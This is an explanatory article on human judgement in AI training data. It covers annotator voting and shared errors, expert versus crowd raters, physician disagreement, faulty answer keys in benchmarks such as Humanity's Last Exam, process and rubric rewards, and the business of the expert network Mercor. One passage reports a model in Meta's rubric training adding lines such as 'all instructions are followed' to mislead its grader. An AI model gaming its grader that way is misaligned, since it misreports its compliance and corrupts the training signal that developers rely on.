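| Judges voting | Each is right 60% of the time on every question | Each is right 45% of the time on every question | Each is right 70% of the time on ordinary questions and 20% on trick questions |
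|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 41% | 68% |
| 25 | 85% | 31% | 79% |

In the last column, one question in five is a trick question with a tempting wrong answer that fools most people. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, and five judges together are right 68% of the time, so a developer who measured only overall accuracy would see no difference from the first case. But on the trick questions, a single judge is right 20% of the time, five judges together are right 6% of the time, and twenty-five are almost never right. Adding more judges cannot raise overall accuracy above 80%.

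Voting also hides errors that annotators share. Developers can normally spot a doubtful question by the disagreement among annotators, but on a third of the trick questions all five judges choose the same wrong answer, so the wrong label shows perfect agreement.

A developer needs to know whether bad labels come from carelessness or from missing knowledge. Careless annotators who guess at random pull accuracy towards 50% but not below it, so extra votes can correct their errors. If the annotators all lack the same knowledge, accuracy can fall below 50% on the questions that need it, and extra votes then make the result worse. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two errors that annotators tend to share: they find longer answers more helpful, and they prefer fluent wrong answers. It recommends expert labels and fact-checking as remedies for fluent errors.

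Developers often discard the information they would need to tell the two cases apart. According to *REALM* (2026), most systems for training models on annotators' answers first take a majority vote and throw away the record of who gave which answer. In a majority vote, one pharmacist's answer counts the same as each of the four laypeople's answers against it. *REALM* proposes keeping the record so that training can allow for differences in annotators' expertise.

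### Judges with and without the knowledge

Machine translation offers one of the most detailed comparisons between crowdworkers and professionals. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a Google Research study, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) revisited an annual competition that ranks translation systems using human ratings. For both English to German and Chinese to English, they took ten translations of the same news articles, including two or three by people, and did not tell the judges which was which.

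Crowdworkers rated each passage from 0 to 6, as did a panel of six professional translators. A separate panel of six professionals highlighted individual errors instead. The researchers assigned five penalty points for most major errors, one for most minor errors, and 25 for a passage too garbled for individual errors to be marked.

Both professional panels ranked every human translation above every machine translation. For Chinese to English, crowdworkers ranked a machine translation first and one of the two human translations seventh out of ten. Their scores also differed much less between translations. Their average scores for the German versions ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16.

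One German translation suggests what misled the crowdworkers. Linguists had reworded an existing translation, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure as much as they could while keeping the meaning. The professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation, and crowdworkers ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the original word by word. The competition's own judges of German, a mix of researchers and translators, had ranked it last despite having some knowledge of translation. Freitag and colleagues think that having to point to an error helps to stop judges from penalising free translations.

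The crowd gave each passage one rating and the professionals gave it three, so part of the gap is noise that more crowd ratings would remove, but they would not remove a shared preference for literal translation. In the original competition, the crowd's ranking of Chinese-to-English systems correlated negatively with the professionals' error counts, although that crowd had a different task. They compared each translation with a human one in English, without consulting the Chinese.

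The professionals also varied widely in strictness. The strictest judge of the Chinese translations assigned almost 80% more error points than the most lenient. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking would need about 950 professional ratings per system for German and about 3,700 for Chinese. So professional ratings also need averaging, but averaging them doesn't produce a preference for literal wording.

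Freitag and colleagues measured everyone against professionals' judgements, which favours professionals. Questions with a definite answer avoid this problem. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 of them for GPQA, a multiple-choice test from 2023 whose answers are meant to be hard to find online. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people without knowledge of the field spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question, with free use of the web, and got 34% right. Guessing among the four options would get 25%. People with a doctorate in the field, or working towards one, got 65% right, or 74% after a correction for mistakes they recognised in retrospect.

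With general ability and half an hour of searching, the non-experts therefore scored only nine percentage points above guessing. Whether a large group of them could do better depends on how their wrong answers are spread. The correct option needs only more votes than any other, which with four options may be well under half. If the wrong votes were spread evenly, each wrong option would get 22%, and a large enough crowd would pick the correct one with 34%. If one plausible wrong option drew 40%, a large crowd would choose that instead. Experts with the right doctorate also gave the wrong answer about a third of the time, so one expert's label on questions this hard is far from certain.

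Developers usually report results on a subset called GPQA Diamond, which contains the 198 questions that two independent experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the test came out, and OpenAI reported 96% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That score isn't directly comparable with the specialists' score, which is 31 points lower, because the subset excludes questions the specialists got wrong and the questions have been public for years. But a non-expert with a current chatbot has much better help on such questions than a web search provided in 2023.

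None of these comparisons separates the effect of credentials from that of knowledge. The professional translators and the scientists had both, and nobody tested a self-taught biologist on GPQA questions. The evidence supports paying for knowledge where laypeople share an error, but it does little to show what a degree adds.

### Physicians who disagree

Physicians have strong credentials, and they still often disagree. HealthBench, published by OpenAI in 2025, is a large test of how well models answer health questions. For part of it, physicians marked whether a single answer met a single written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these marks from 186 physicians and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

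Nearly all the cases had two graders. The overall pass rate was 77%, so two people who each passed 77% of cases at random would disagree on about 35% of them. The physicians disagreed less often than that, but a developer who relied on one physician's mark would often have received a different mark from another.

Hiring stricter or more lenient physicians would change little. Differences between individual physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in marks, and removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign that physicians agreed more when judging within their own specialty, but this test was weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the kinds of cases the physician had graded.

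Missing information mattered more. In a separate group process, physicians had sorted some of the health questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Where a question left out relevant facts or used ambiguous wording, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases. Where the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. The fault that Borgohain and Mariathas could identify was therefore in how the questions were written. The physicians seem to have known when medicine had no clear answer and agreed about it.

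Even so, this explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest may come from physicians being inconsistent with themselves. In an earlier study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice, months or more apart, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time for a borderline category of abnormal tissue. No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from this inconsistency.

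Another part of the disagreement may not be error. HealthBench attributes some of it to differences in risk tolerance and communication style. In Coyne's terms, a physician who marks down an answer for failing to send a worried parent to hospital may be expressing a view about acceptable risk, and two equally knowledgeable colleagues can disagree about that.

### Wrong answers in tests that experts wrote

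Disagreement between graders shows up as soon as a second person grades, but a wrong answer key is harder to notice because it is the standard that answers are checked against. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions across dozens of subjects, shows how such errors get in. Its organisers collected questions from subject specialists around the world and accepted a question only if leading models failed it. Graduate-level reviewers then gave feedback, and the organisers and further experts approved the final set.

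FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for scientists, used its own AI literature agent and independent specialists to check the answers to the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the literature directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. A later check by the exam's organisers put disagreement at 18% for a health-focused subset, or 25% when one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed, so the measured error rate depends on how many experts must object.

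The exam's physics questions had faults too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of them and found 16 whose official answers were wrong or physically impossible. Others had more than one defensible answer. One uses Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of loading cycles it survives, and its answer depends on the maximum number of cycles assumed. The official answer assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a physicist who picks it is marked wrong without having made a mistake. The question's author knew the physics but left this assumption out of the wording.

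The largest review, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole exam. The project, at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, used outside specialists and repeated attempts by several models, and its own experts made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the remaining 689 with the expertise and evidence they had.

More than 27% of the exam's questions are probably sound, because the revisions fixed notation and missing conditions as well as wrong answers, and the unsettled group includes questions outside the fields that the team felt able to check. Models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions that had errors in their wording or official answer. This is consistent with the models having been right on some of those questions before the revision.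 But disagreement with models was one of the signals used to select questions for review, so the process was better at finding errors that had lowered models' scores than errors that had raised them.

Much of the trouble comes from how the organisers chose questions. Suppose specialists write 100 questions and get the answer wrong on five of them. A model solves 80% of the 95 sound questions but never gives the wrong answers in the key for the other five. If the organisers keep only the questions the model fails, they keep 19 sound questions and all five faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. With a stronger model that solves 90% of the sound questions, the share for the same experts rises to about a third. Experts may therefore make mistakes far less often in their ordinary work than the exam suggests.

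Review did not catch the faulty questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. Some question writers may also have lacked knowledge, since the literature contradicted so many of their answers, but the filter and the quick review would have led to many errors even with excellent writers.

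Expert-written data can contain many errors even in mathematics, which should be the easiest subject to get right because a proof can settle the answer. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems, many of them at research level, written by mathematicians for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The mathematicians invented the problems themselves, so ignorance of the mathematics is unlikely to explain so many errors. Slips in long calculations or missing conditions are more likely, and either way the original review missed them. Few people can check each problem, and they have to solve it to be sure the answer is right.

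People also make mistakes when they write the verifiers that check code. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks drawn from real software projects, which programmers screened for fairness before its release. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks that models most often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the full set, and the audit did not cover the other 362. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

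The fault here was in the checking. A test can require a detail that the task description never mentions, such as a particular function name, and fail a program that fully meets the description. Someone comparing the task and the test might spot the mismatch, but only by imagining correct solutions other than the one the project's developers wrote.

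## What experts are paid to produce

InstructGPT annotators ranked a few answers at a time, while Katya, the former journalist at Mercor, spent hours on each task. The article in 凤凰网 draws on interviews with more than 30 workers like her, including a retail specialist who at first had eight hours for a single task. These workers mostly write what they submit, such as an answer, a list of criteria or a folder of invented documents. An earlier kind of expert work was closer to the old comparisons, because annotators still judged model-written text.

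### Grading a solution line by line

Checking the final answer to a mathematics problem shows whether a solution worked but not where it went wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), an OpenAI paper, compared this kind of checking with having a person judge every step.

OpenAI researchers had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to problems from MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, with one step on each line. In one problem, the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. The model's solution calls the numerator *x* and the denominator 3*x* − 7, sets the fraction equal to 2/5, and multiplies out to get 5*x* = 6*x* − 14, so *x* is 14. An annotator marked each line as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered doubtful cases, such as a valid step that didn't help.

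Annotators saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because the researchers did not want to favour one method. In the first phase, annotators could write a step themselves when all the model's suggestions were wrong. Many solutions in this phase contained reasonable statements but made no progress towards an answer. For the second phase, which produced about 95% of the data, the researchers generated whole solutions in advance and ended the task at the first wrong step. They mostly picked solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current reward model rated highly, since it must have missed an error in each.

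To join the second phase, annotators had to mark 30 test solutions and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. The researchers kept mixing in test questions and removed people whose work deteriorated. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on individual steps in 75,000 solutions, or roughly eleven per solution.

The reward model trained on these labels estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the probabilities to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 95% each give about 60%, and a single step at 10% keeps the score below 10%. Lightman and colleagues had GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and let the reward model choose one. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from recent American school exams and mathematics competitions, with 100 solutions to each, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8%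 for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

The comparison was not clean because the two reward models had learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large reward model, instead of human annotators, labelled the same solutions both step by step and as a whole. Training on step labels still gave better results. An earlier study of primary-school mathematics had found little difference in final performance between the two methods, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to its smaller amount of step-level data.

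Developers no longer depend on people for most labels of this kind. *MM-PRM* (2025) calls PRM800K's approach costly and difficult to scale, and describes a common substitute in which a model continues the solution many times from a given step. If few of the continuations reach the right answer, the step was probably bad. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) mentions training on the output of formal verification tools, which check reasoning by program. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which concerns models that search for information before answering, a language model labelled the steps, and the researchers audited only 50 cases, agreeing with 84% of its labels. In a separate audit by a stronger model, agreement was high on steps that gave an answer but barely above chance on the few reasoning steps, which were judged on whether the thought added anything useful.

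### Reference answers and written reasoning

A reference answer, which workers also call a golden output, is an expert's own answer to a problem. It can be a demonstration for the model to imitate, as in InstructGPT, or a standard for grading the model's attempts.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Scale AI, includes a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The usual formula gives a dose of 780 milliequivalents (40 × 65 × 0.3), but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the imbalance too quickly can cause harm. A grader using only the formula would have favoured a dose five times as large as the recommended one.

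In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues also found that expert answers were more useful for grading a model's attempts than as examples to imitate. They trained the same small model in several ways on part of HealthBench and scored it on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts. The model scored 20.4% when trained to imitate expert answers. It scored 31.7% when a grader model compared its attempts with a reference answer and marked them from 1 to 10, and 23.9% when the grader had no reference answer.

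Some workers also write reasoning traces. According to 凤凰网, they explain each step towards the reference answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud, so that a model can use the explanation on similar tasks. OpenAI's contract programmers were doing something similar in 2023. For the bicarbonate question, a trace could explain why a doctor calculates 780 and then gives 150, which the answer alone doesn't show. But a specialist may recognise the right answer at once and work out the reasons afterwards. A reviewer can check whether a trace is sound, but not whether it describes how the expert reached the answer.

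### How a rubric becomes a reward

Developers increasingly use rubrics to score a model's attempts at problems with no single checkable answer. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that an expert writes for one problem. A grader model checks each attempt against the criteria.

Suppose an American tax adviser writes this problem. A single woman bought a house for $300,000, added an extension for $50,000, lived there for six years and sold it for $700,000. How much of her gain is taxable? The extension raises her cost to $350,000, so the gain is $350,000. A single owner can exclude up to $250,000 of gain if she owned the house and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years, which leaves $100,000 taxable. The adviser writes five criteria for a good memo to the client, and the model attempts the memo three times.

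| Criterion | Weight | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the taxable gain as $100,000 | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adds the extension to the cost of the house | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Applies the exclusion and checks the two-year test | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Warns that a separate 3.8% tax on investment income may apply | 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uses language the client can follow | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
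| Points out of 15 | | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| Reward | | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The reward is the weight of the criteria an attempt meets, divided by the total weight:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here *w* is the weight of a criterion, and *c* is 1 if the attempt meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Memo B earns (5 + 3 + 4) / 15 = 0.80. The training algorithm that Gunjal and colleagues used then compares each attempt with its group's average, here 0.67. Memo B is 0.13 above average and memo C is 0.07 above, so training makes answers like them more likely. Memo A is 0.20 below, so answers like it become less likely. Gunjal and colleagues used groups of 16 attempts.

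Memo A reads smoothly, and a layperson might well choose it over memo B. A tax adviser would choose memo B, but the comparison would record only that choice. The reward model would need many other comparisons to learn whether the extension, the exclusion or the writing style decided it, whereas the rubric lists the reasons. A rubric score also does not depend on the other attempts. If all three memos had omitted the extension, a comparison would still have produced a winner, but all three would have lost marks under the rubric.

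The grader needs very little tax knowledge, because the adviser has put the answer into the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues recommend writing each criterion so that a grader can check it alone, without specialist knowledge. They found that a rubric helped grader models of every size tell a practitioner-approved health answer from an altered one, and that the smallest graders gained most. People sometimes grade too. Angelo (2026) reports in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* that Mercor's contractors use detailed rubrics to mark work such as financial memos and legal briefs.

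Some criteria do not need a grader model. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sends criteria with a definite target to a program and leaves the rest to a model. A program could check for the $100,000 in the tax memo, but it could not judge whether the client could follow the memo.

Rubrics can also penalise mistakes. The adviser might add a criterion worth −5 points for telling the client that she need not report the sale, which would cut memo B from 12 points to 7. *MetaRubric* (2026) specifies that a negative criterion is "met" when the bad behaviour is present. A grader that took "met" to mean "passed" would penalise the memos that avoided the mistake. *V-Rubrics* (2026) words such criteria as things to avoid, and a confirmed violation cancels the credit earned elsewhere.

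Adding up points loses some information. A memo that gave the right figure, applied the exclusion and mentioned the investment tax, but left out the extension and used jargon, would earn 11 points, the same as memo C. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) criticise the weighted sum for this in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. They add that fixed weights express how much a criterion should count, not how well it separates a model's current attempts.

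### Training on rubrics that experts wrote

Language models wrote most of the rubrics in Gunjal and colleagues' paper, but one experiment used rubrics that physicians had written for HealthBench. The model trained on the physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. Training on model-written rubrics gave 35.9% when the model writing them had reference answers, and 32.0% when it didn't. Gunjal and colleagues treat the 34.8% and 35.9% scores as comparable. In these runs the grader gave one overall mark based on the whole rubric instead of adding up points, so the runs test the value of the criteria more than the value of the weighted sum.

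The weights given to criteria may matter less than the criteria themselves. In a further test with model-written rubrics, removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional changed the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. A fixed set of general criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. This supports paying an expert to write new criteria for each problem, although doing so makes the work slow.

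Meta tried to get around that slowness. He, Li and colleagues (2025) bought prompts and rubrics from Surge AI for *AdvancedIF*, a test of how well models follow complicated instructions. One rubric, for a list of hikes in the Ozarks, checks whether there are five to eight hikes, whether each trail name is bold, italic and underlined, and whether the hikes run from shortest to longest. The paper calls the rubric writers experts, but checking a list like this requires patience more than a credential.

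Meta had far more training prompts than people could write rubrics for, so He et al. used thousands of human-written rubrics to teach a copy of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model to write new ones. They trained another copy as the grader, using annotators' yes-or-no verdicts and explanations. The grader's agreement with people rose from 0.515 to 0.728 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so it still made many mistakes.

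Training with these two tools raised the share of answers that met every criterion in Meta's test from 51.4% to 58.1%. The score on another organisation's test of long conversations rose from 37.4% to 40.3%, and the score on an older test, already about 90%, hardly changed. He and colleagues used an all-or-nothing reward, in which an answer gets 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so all three tax memos would have received 0. Rewarding the fraction of criteria met gave 53.6% overall on Meta's test. That test also counts only perfect answers, which favours the all-or-nothing reward, and the fractional reward did better on instructions spread over several turns of a conversation.

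*Autorubric* (2026) reports an experiment that trained a small model directly on the human-written criteria, using 402 of Meta's prompts with an average of 7.4 criteria each. The model's score on held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795. It improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and still failed some about facts and content. This is a modest result from one run, but it suggests that models trained on a rubric learn the easier criteria first.

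### How far an expert hour goes

The same experiment shows how many times training can reuse a rubric. In each of its 50 rounds, the model wrote eight answers to each of 32 prompts, for a total of 12,800 answers. A grader model checked every answer against about seven criteria, producing roughly 95,000 verdicts for about $12. It used each rubric to score about 40 answers, all written after the person who wrote the rubric had finished work.

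If an expert needed ten minutes to read and mark an answer, marking 40 would take almost seven hours. The next training run would produce different answers that needed new marks, but a rubric would still apply. A developer can also use the same rubric to train several models or to test later ones.

Training also reuses comparisons, through the reward model, but a single comparison changes that model only slightly, and the model may learn the wrong thing from it. A rubric applies in full from the first attempt, but only to the problem it was written for. It stops being useful for training once every attempt meets every criterion, because all the scores then equal the group average. Longer rubrics need more grading, so Yazdani and colleagues propose checking only some of the criteria.

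### What the list leaves out

A memo that met all five of the tax adviser's criteria but cited an invented court case would earn full marks. No criterion mentions court cases, so training would not discourage the invention. An adviser comparing two complete memos would probably have noticed it. Gunjal and colleagues similarly point out that writing criteria for mistakes requires someone to anticipate what will go wrong. In their test, removing the model-written criteria for mistakes made no difference to the score.

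Models can also exploit weaknesses in how a grader applies a rubric. Early in Meta's training, the model began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the grader. He and colleagues fixed this by adding two criteria to every prompt. One required a clean answer without long self-evaluations, and the other required that the answer not be cut off. They could write these criteria only after seeing what the model did.

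A rubric can also repeat a mistake in its question. One chemistry problem in Gunjal and colleagues' training data asks how "immulcifiers" (probably a garbled form of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The model that wrote the rubric allotted four points to explaining the effect of immulcifiers, so an answer that pointed out the error could lose marks.

Bai and colleagues valued comparisons because some judgements are hard to put into criteria. Vendors nevertheless look for people who can state such judgements explicitly. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, which reproduces parts of the Verge article in English, quotes an advert for experts in the humour of young North American teenagers. Applicants must be able to "explain humor using clear, logical language", whereas a comparison would only require them to pick the funnier joke.

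### Problems the model must fail

A rubric has little training value if the model already solves the problem every time, so developers sometimes pay only for stumpers, problems that a current model fails. Meta used this rule for its test, keeping a prompt only if the model's last reply broke an instruction.

Writing questions that stump models requires knowing the models' weaknesses as well as the subject. 凤凰网 notes that a model may solve advanced physics problems and then tell a traveller to change between two railway lines that never meet. The retail specialist tried to stump models by asking them to build a dashboard for managing stock. Her time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She began asking ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to change her question so that they could not answer it, then had another chatbot make the wording sound more human.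 Vendors forbid this, but her account suggests that tight time limits can push even specialists towards using chatbots.

A problem may stump a model because the problem is faulty, as many in Humanity's Last Exam were. A useful problem also has to leave the model some chance of success. If every attempt scores zero, training has no basis for favoring one over another, just as when every attempt is perfect. A rubric that gives partial credit helps because it can separate better failed attempts from worse ones. Problems that stump models also become harder to find as models improve, which raises the cost of each one.

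### Invented companies

Developers now also want agents to do office work that takes many steps. Agents are models that can act on a computer by opening files or sending messages. To test and train them, Mercor has teams of lawyers, consultants, bankers, teachers and personnel managers build imaginary workplaces, which it calls world-building. According to 凤凰网, each team receives its own email, calendar and chat accounts and acts out a project in its profession, producing 100 files or more. One scenario concerned a mining company deciding whether to enter the data-centre business. A worker recalled spending 16 hours a day on the files for several days.

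A second team then looks for tasks that an agent fails when working with the presentations, meeting notes and financial forecasts. When it finds one, it writes a reference answer and a more detailed rubric. One team was called something like "Management Consulting World No. 133", which led workers to guess that hundreds or thousands of people were involved.

A simulated workplace can test abilities that a single question can't. For example, an early forecast might contain a figure that a later email corrects, and the agent would have to find both and use the corrected one. The simulation's creators know which figure is right because they invented it, and they don't have to expose a real client's confidential documents. But the simulation contains only the confusion they thought to include, so an agent could do well there and still fail in a real office, where mistakes are unplanned.

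The method is also used for work that seems far from computers. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida who writes tasks for Mercor in the evenings. In one task, a model must write the social history of a primary-school pupil who needs a special education plan, using invented interviews with the parents and the child, school records and a medical report. Kozak's team has 40 people, and other teams review the model's answers and add information. She thinks about 70% of effective social work is the human part, such as listening to a family and winning its trust, which a folder of documents cannot test.

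## How an expert-network company works

Somebody has to find, instruct and pay the teams that build Mercor's imaginary workplaces, and check their files. A developer can do this itself, as xAI does with many of its AI tutors, or pay an expert network to do it.

### Four ways to buy human judgement

An expert network recruits specialists much as a staffing agency does, but it also manages their work and delivers finished answers, rubrics or test tasks. With a staffing agency, the client manages the specialists once they start. An outsourced labelling firm such as Sama employs its own staff and trains them to follow the buyer's instructions. On a microtask marketplace such as Mechanical Turk, the buyer posts small jobs at a fixed price and then decides which answers to trust.

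| Business | Who does the work | Who manages and checks it | What the buyer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microtask marketplace | Anyone who signs up, for a price per task | The buyer | Unchecked answers |
| Outsourced labelling firm | The firm's own staff, mostly generalists | The firm | Labels made to the buyer's instructions |
| Staffing agency | Skilled people placed with the client | The client | People's time |
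| Expert network | Specialists on contract, project by project | The network, partly through other contractors | Reviewed answers, rubrics and tasks |

Mercor has been in two rows of this table, first as a hiring platform and then as a supplier of training data. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors, dates the change to 2024 and 2025. When Mercor's annualized sales reached $50 million, it had 30 full-time employees in the United States and 20 contractors in India. That staff was too small to read everything the specialists wrote, which helps explain why Mercor relies on software and on contractors who review one another's work.

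### One project, from request to delivery

If a developer wants a model that can handle insurance paperwork, Mercor first has to find people who do that work. In an advert titled *Policy Administration Expert*, it asks for people who know tasks such as amending policies, auditing premiums or filing documents with state regulators, and who can turn their reasoning about them into rubrics. Professional certificates are preferred but not required.

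Applicants often hear of such jobs indirectly. Katya, the former journalist, clicked on a LinkedIn post by a company called Crossing Hurdles and landed on a Mercor page that looked so suspicious she closed it. The Wall Street Journal reports that people can earn $250 for each recruit they bring in. The bonus has helped fill LinkedIn with adverts and spread the belief that Mercor is a scam, which the Journal says is false.

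A weak job market makes recruiting easier. Handshake, a careers site for students and graduates, now runs its own expert network. In August 2025 it found that job adverts on its site had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per job had risen by 26%, according to 凤凰网. Expert networks might struggle to fill projects at the same pay rates if those graduates had better offers.

Applying for the insurance job takes 20 to 30 minutes, including a résumé, a form and an interview with an AI system. Katya's interviewer, a male voice called Melvin, asked specific questions about her résumé. Bianet, a Turkish news site, reports that some networks' systems also count applicants' filler words and words per minute, and use pace and enunciation to estimate how logically they think. These measures are a doubtful guide to knowledge of insurance, and could work against a good specialist who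 is nervous or speaking a third language. Bianet found people with doctorates on Reddit who had failed these interviews and saw no pattern in who passed.

Mercor also offers some applicants a paid trial, on which it gives no direct feedback, and its training course in writing rubrics takes most people three to five hours. Both involve the work itself, so they should be better tests of annotation skill than a conversation.

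People who pass become independent contractors after a background check that usually takes one to two weeks. Mercor offers no permanent jobs. Most contracts pay by the hour up to a weekly limit, but some pay a fixed sum for a set of tasks, only after Mercor has approved all of them. In its contract guide, Mercor warns that it may cancel fixed-sum contracts without notice if the customer changes its plans.

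Contractors have little room to negotiate. Laura Kittel, an academic interviewed by the Journal, understood her contract to grant free rights to her past and future papers. When she tried to change it, Melvin replied by email that she could not. Mercor says the clause covers only work that a contractor chooses to use in a project.

The specialist then joins a Slack channel, attends an online briefing and installs Insightful, a program that records working time. Hourly pay gives people a reason to work slowly, so Mercor pays only for hours that Insightful has recorded. The program takes screenshots, and staff check the logs each week. Mercor says that if a contractor works for two hours and leaves the timer running for another four, it pays only for the two. It warns that anyone whose hours it has to cut should not expect to stay on the project. It also says that a person always makes the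 final decision to withhold pay.

Some contractors write rubrics, while others grade the rubrics or use them to mark a model's answers. Someone applying a rubric may therefore notice a vague criterion that the first reviewer missed. Project leads return faulty work with comments and may drop a contractor whose second version is still poor, though Mercor still pays for the hours. Approved work goes to the developer, who may ask for something different halfway through. When that happens, Mercor sometimes changes the whole project from hourly pay to payment per task, or back. Contractors can refuse the new terms, but Mercor may then pause or end their contracts.

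### Where the developer's money goes

The expert network Mercor took in $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's July 2026 report *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The total was 70% more than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for that year. About two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors, according to a Chinese summary of the same reporting, 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*.

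Gross revenue is everything customers pay, and net revenue is what remains after the contractors' share. If a developer pays $90 for an hour of a specialist's time and the specialist receives $60, gross revenue is $90 and net revenue is $30. Of Mercor's $614 million in gross revenue, about $409 million went to contractors. The other $205 million was net revenue, which had to cover staff, software and other costs.

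A network that reports gross revenue looks three times as big as an identical one that reports only its own share. Accounting rules generally let a company report gross revenue when it controls the service it sells, but only its fee when it arranges a sale between two others. Mercor manages and reviews the work, so it has a reasonable case for reporting gross revenue. In *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*, Zeff reports the defence that audit firms recommend this method and that Surge AI and Scale AI also use it.

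Annualised revenue, usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, can mislead more. In September 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) put Mercor's annualised revenue at more than $450 million, but its revenue for the whole year was about $361 million. By June 2026, the annualised figure was $2 billion. Companies call such revenue "recurring" when customers have long subscriptions, but Katya's first project at Mercor ended within days of her starting.

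Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. According to 茄子, Mercor forecasts 46% for 2027 and 56% for 2030. SiliconANGLE reports that Mercor's website describes its charge as a flat percentage fee, which would leave the margin unchanged however fast sales grew. To reach 56%, Mercor would have to raise its fee, pay contractors a smaller share of revenue or sell more products that need little contractor time.

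Mercor seems to be trying the last of these options. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds replicas of business software where AI agents can practise office tasks. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, notes that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had invested in Deeptune himself, which raises the question of a conflict of interest. Some researchers expect such simulations to replace some of human graders' work, but Mercor says people will remain irreplaceable in difficult, high-stakes fields such as law.

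Relying on a few customers is another risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the largest customers, and any of them could hire its own specialists or buy less. Mercor forecasts that makers of foundation models will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells to more start-ups and large companies. Its fundraising material lists the bank Citi as a customer. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor also hopes to work for Chinese developers. These forecasts deserve caution because Mercor made them while raising money from investors.

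On 10 November 2026, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025 (CNA, 2026). Part of the deal let employees sell their shares, so not all the money was new funding for the company. The valuation is ten times Mercor's annualised gross revenue in June, but about thirty times the third of that revenue left after it pays contractors.

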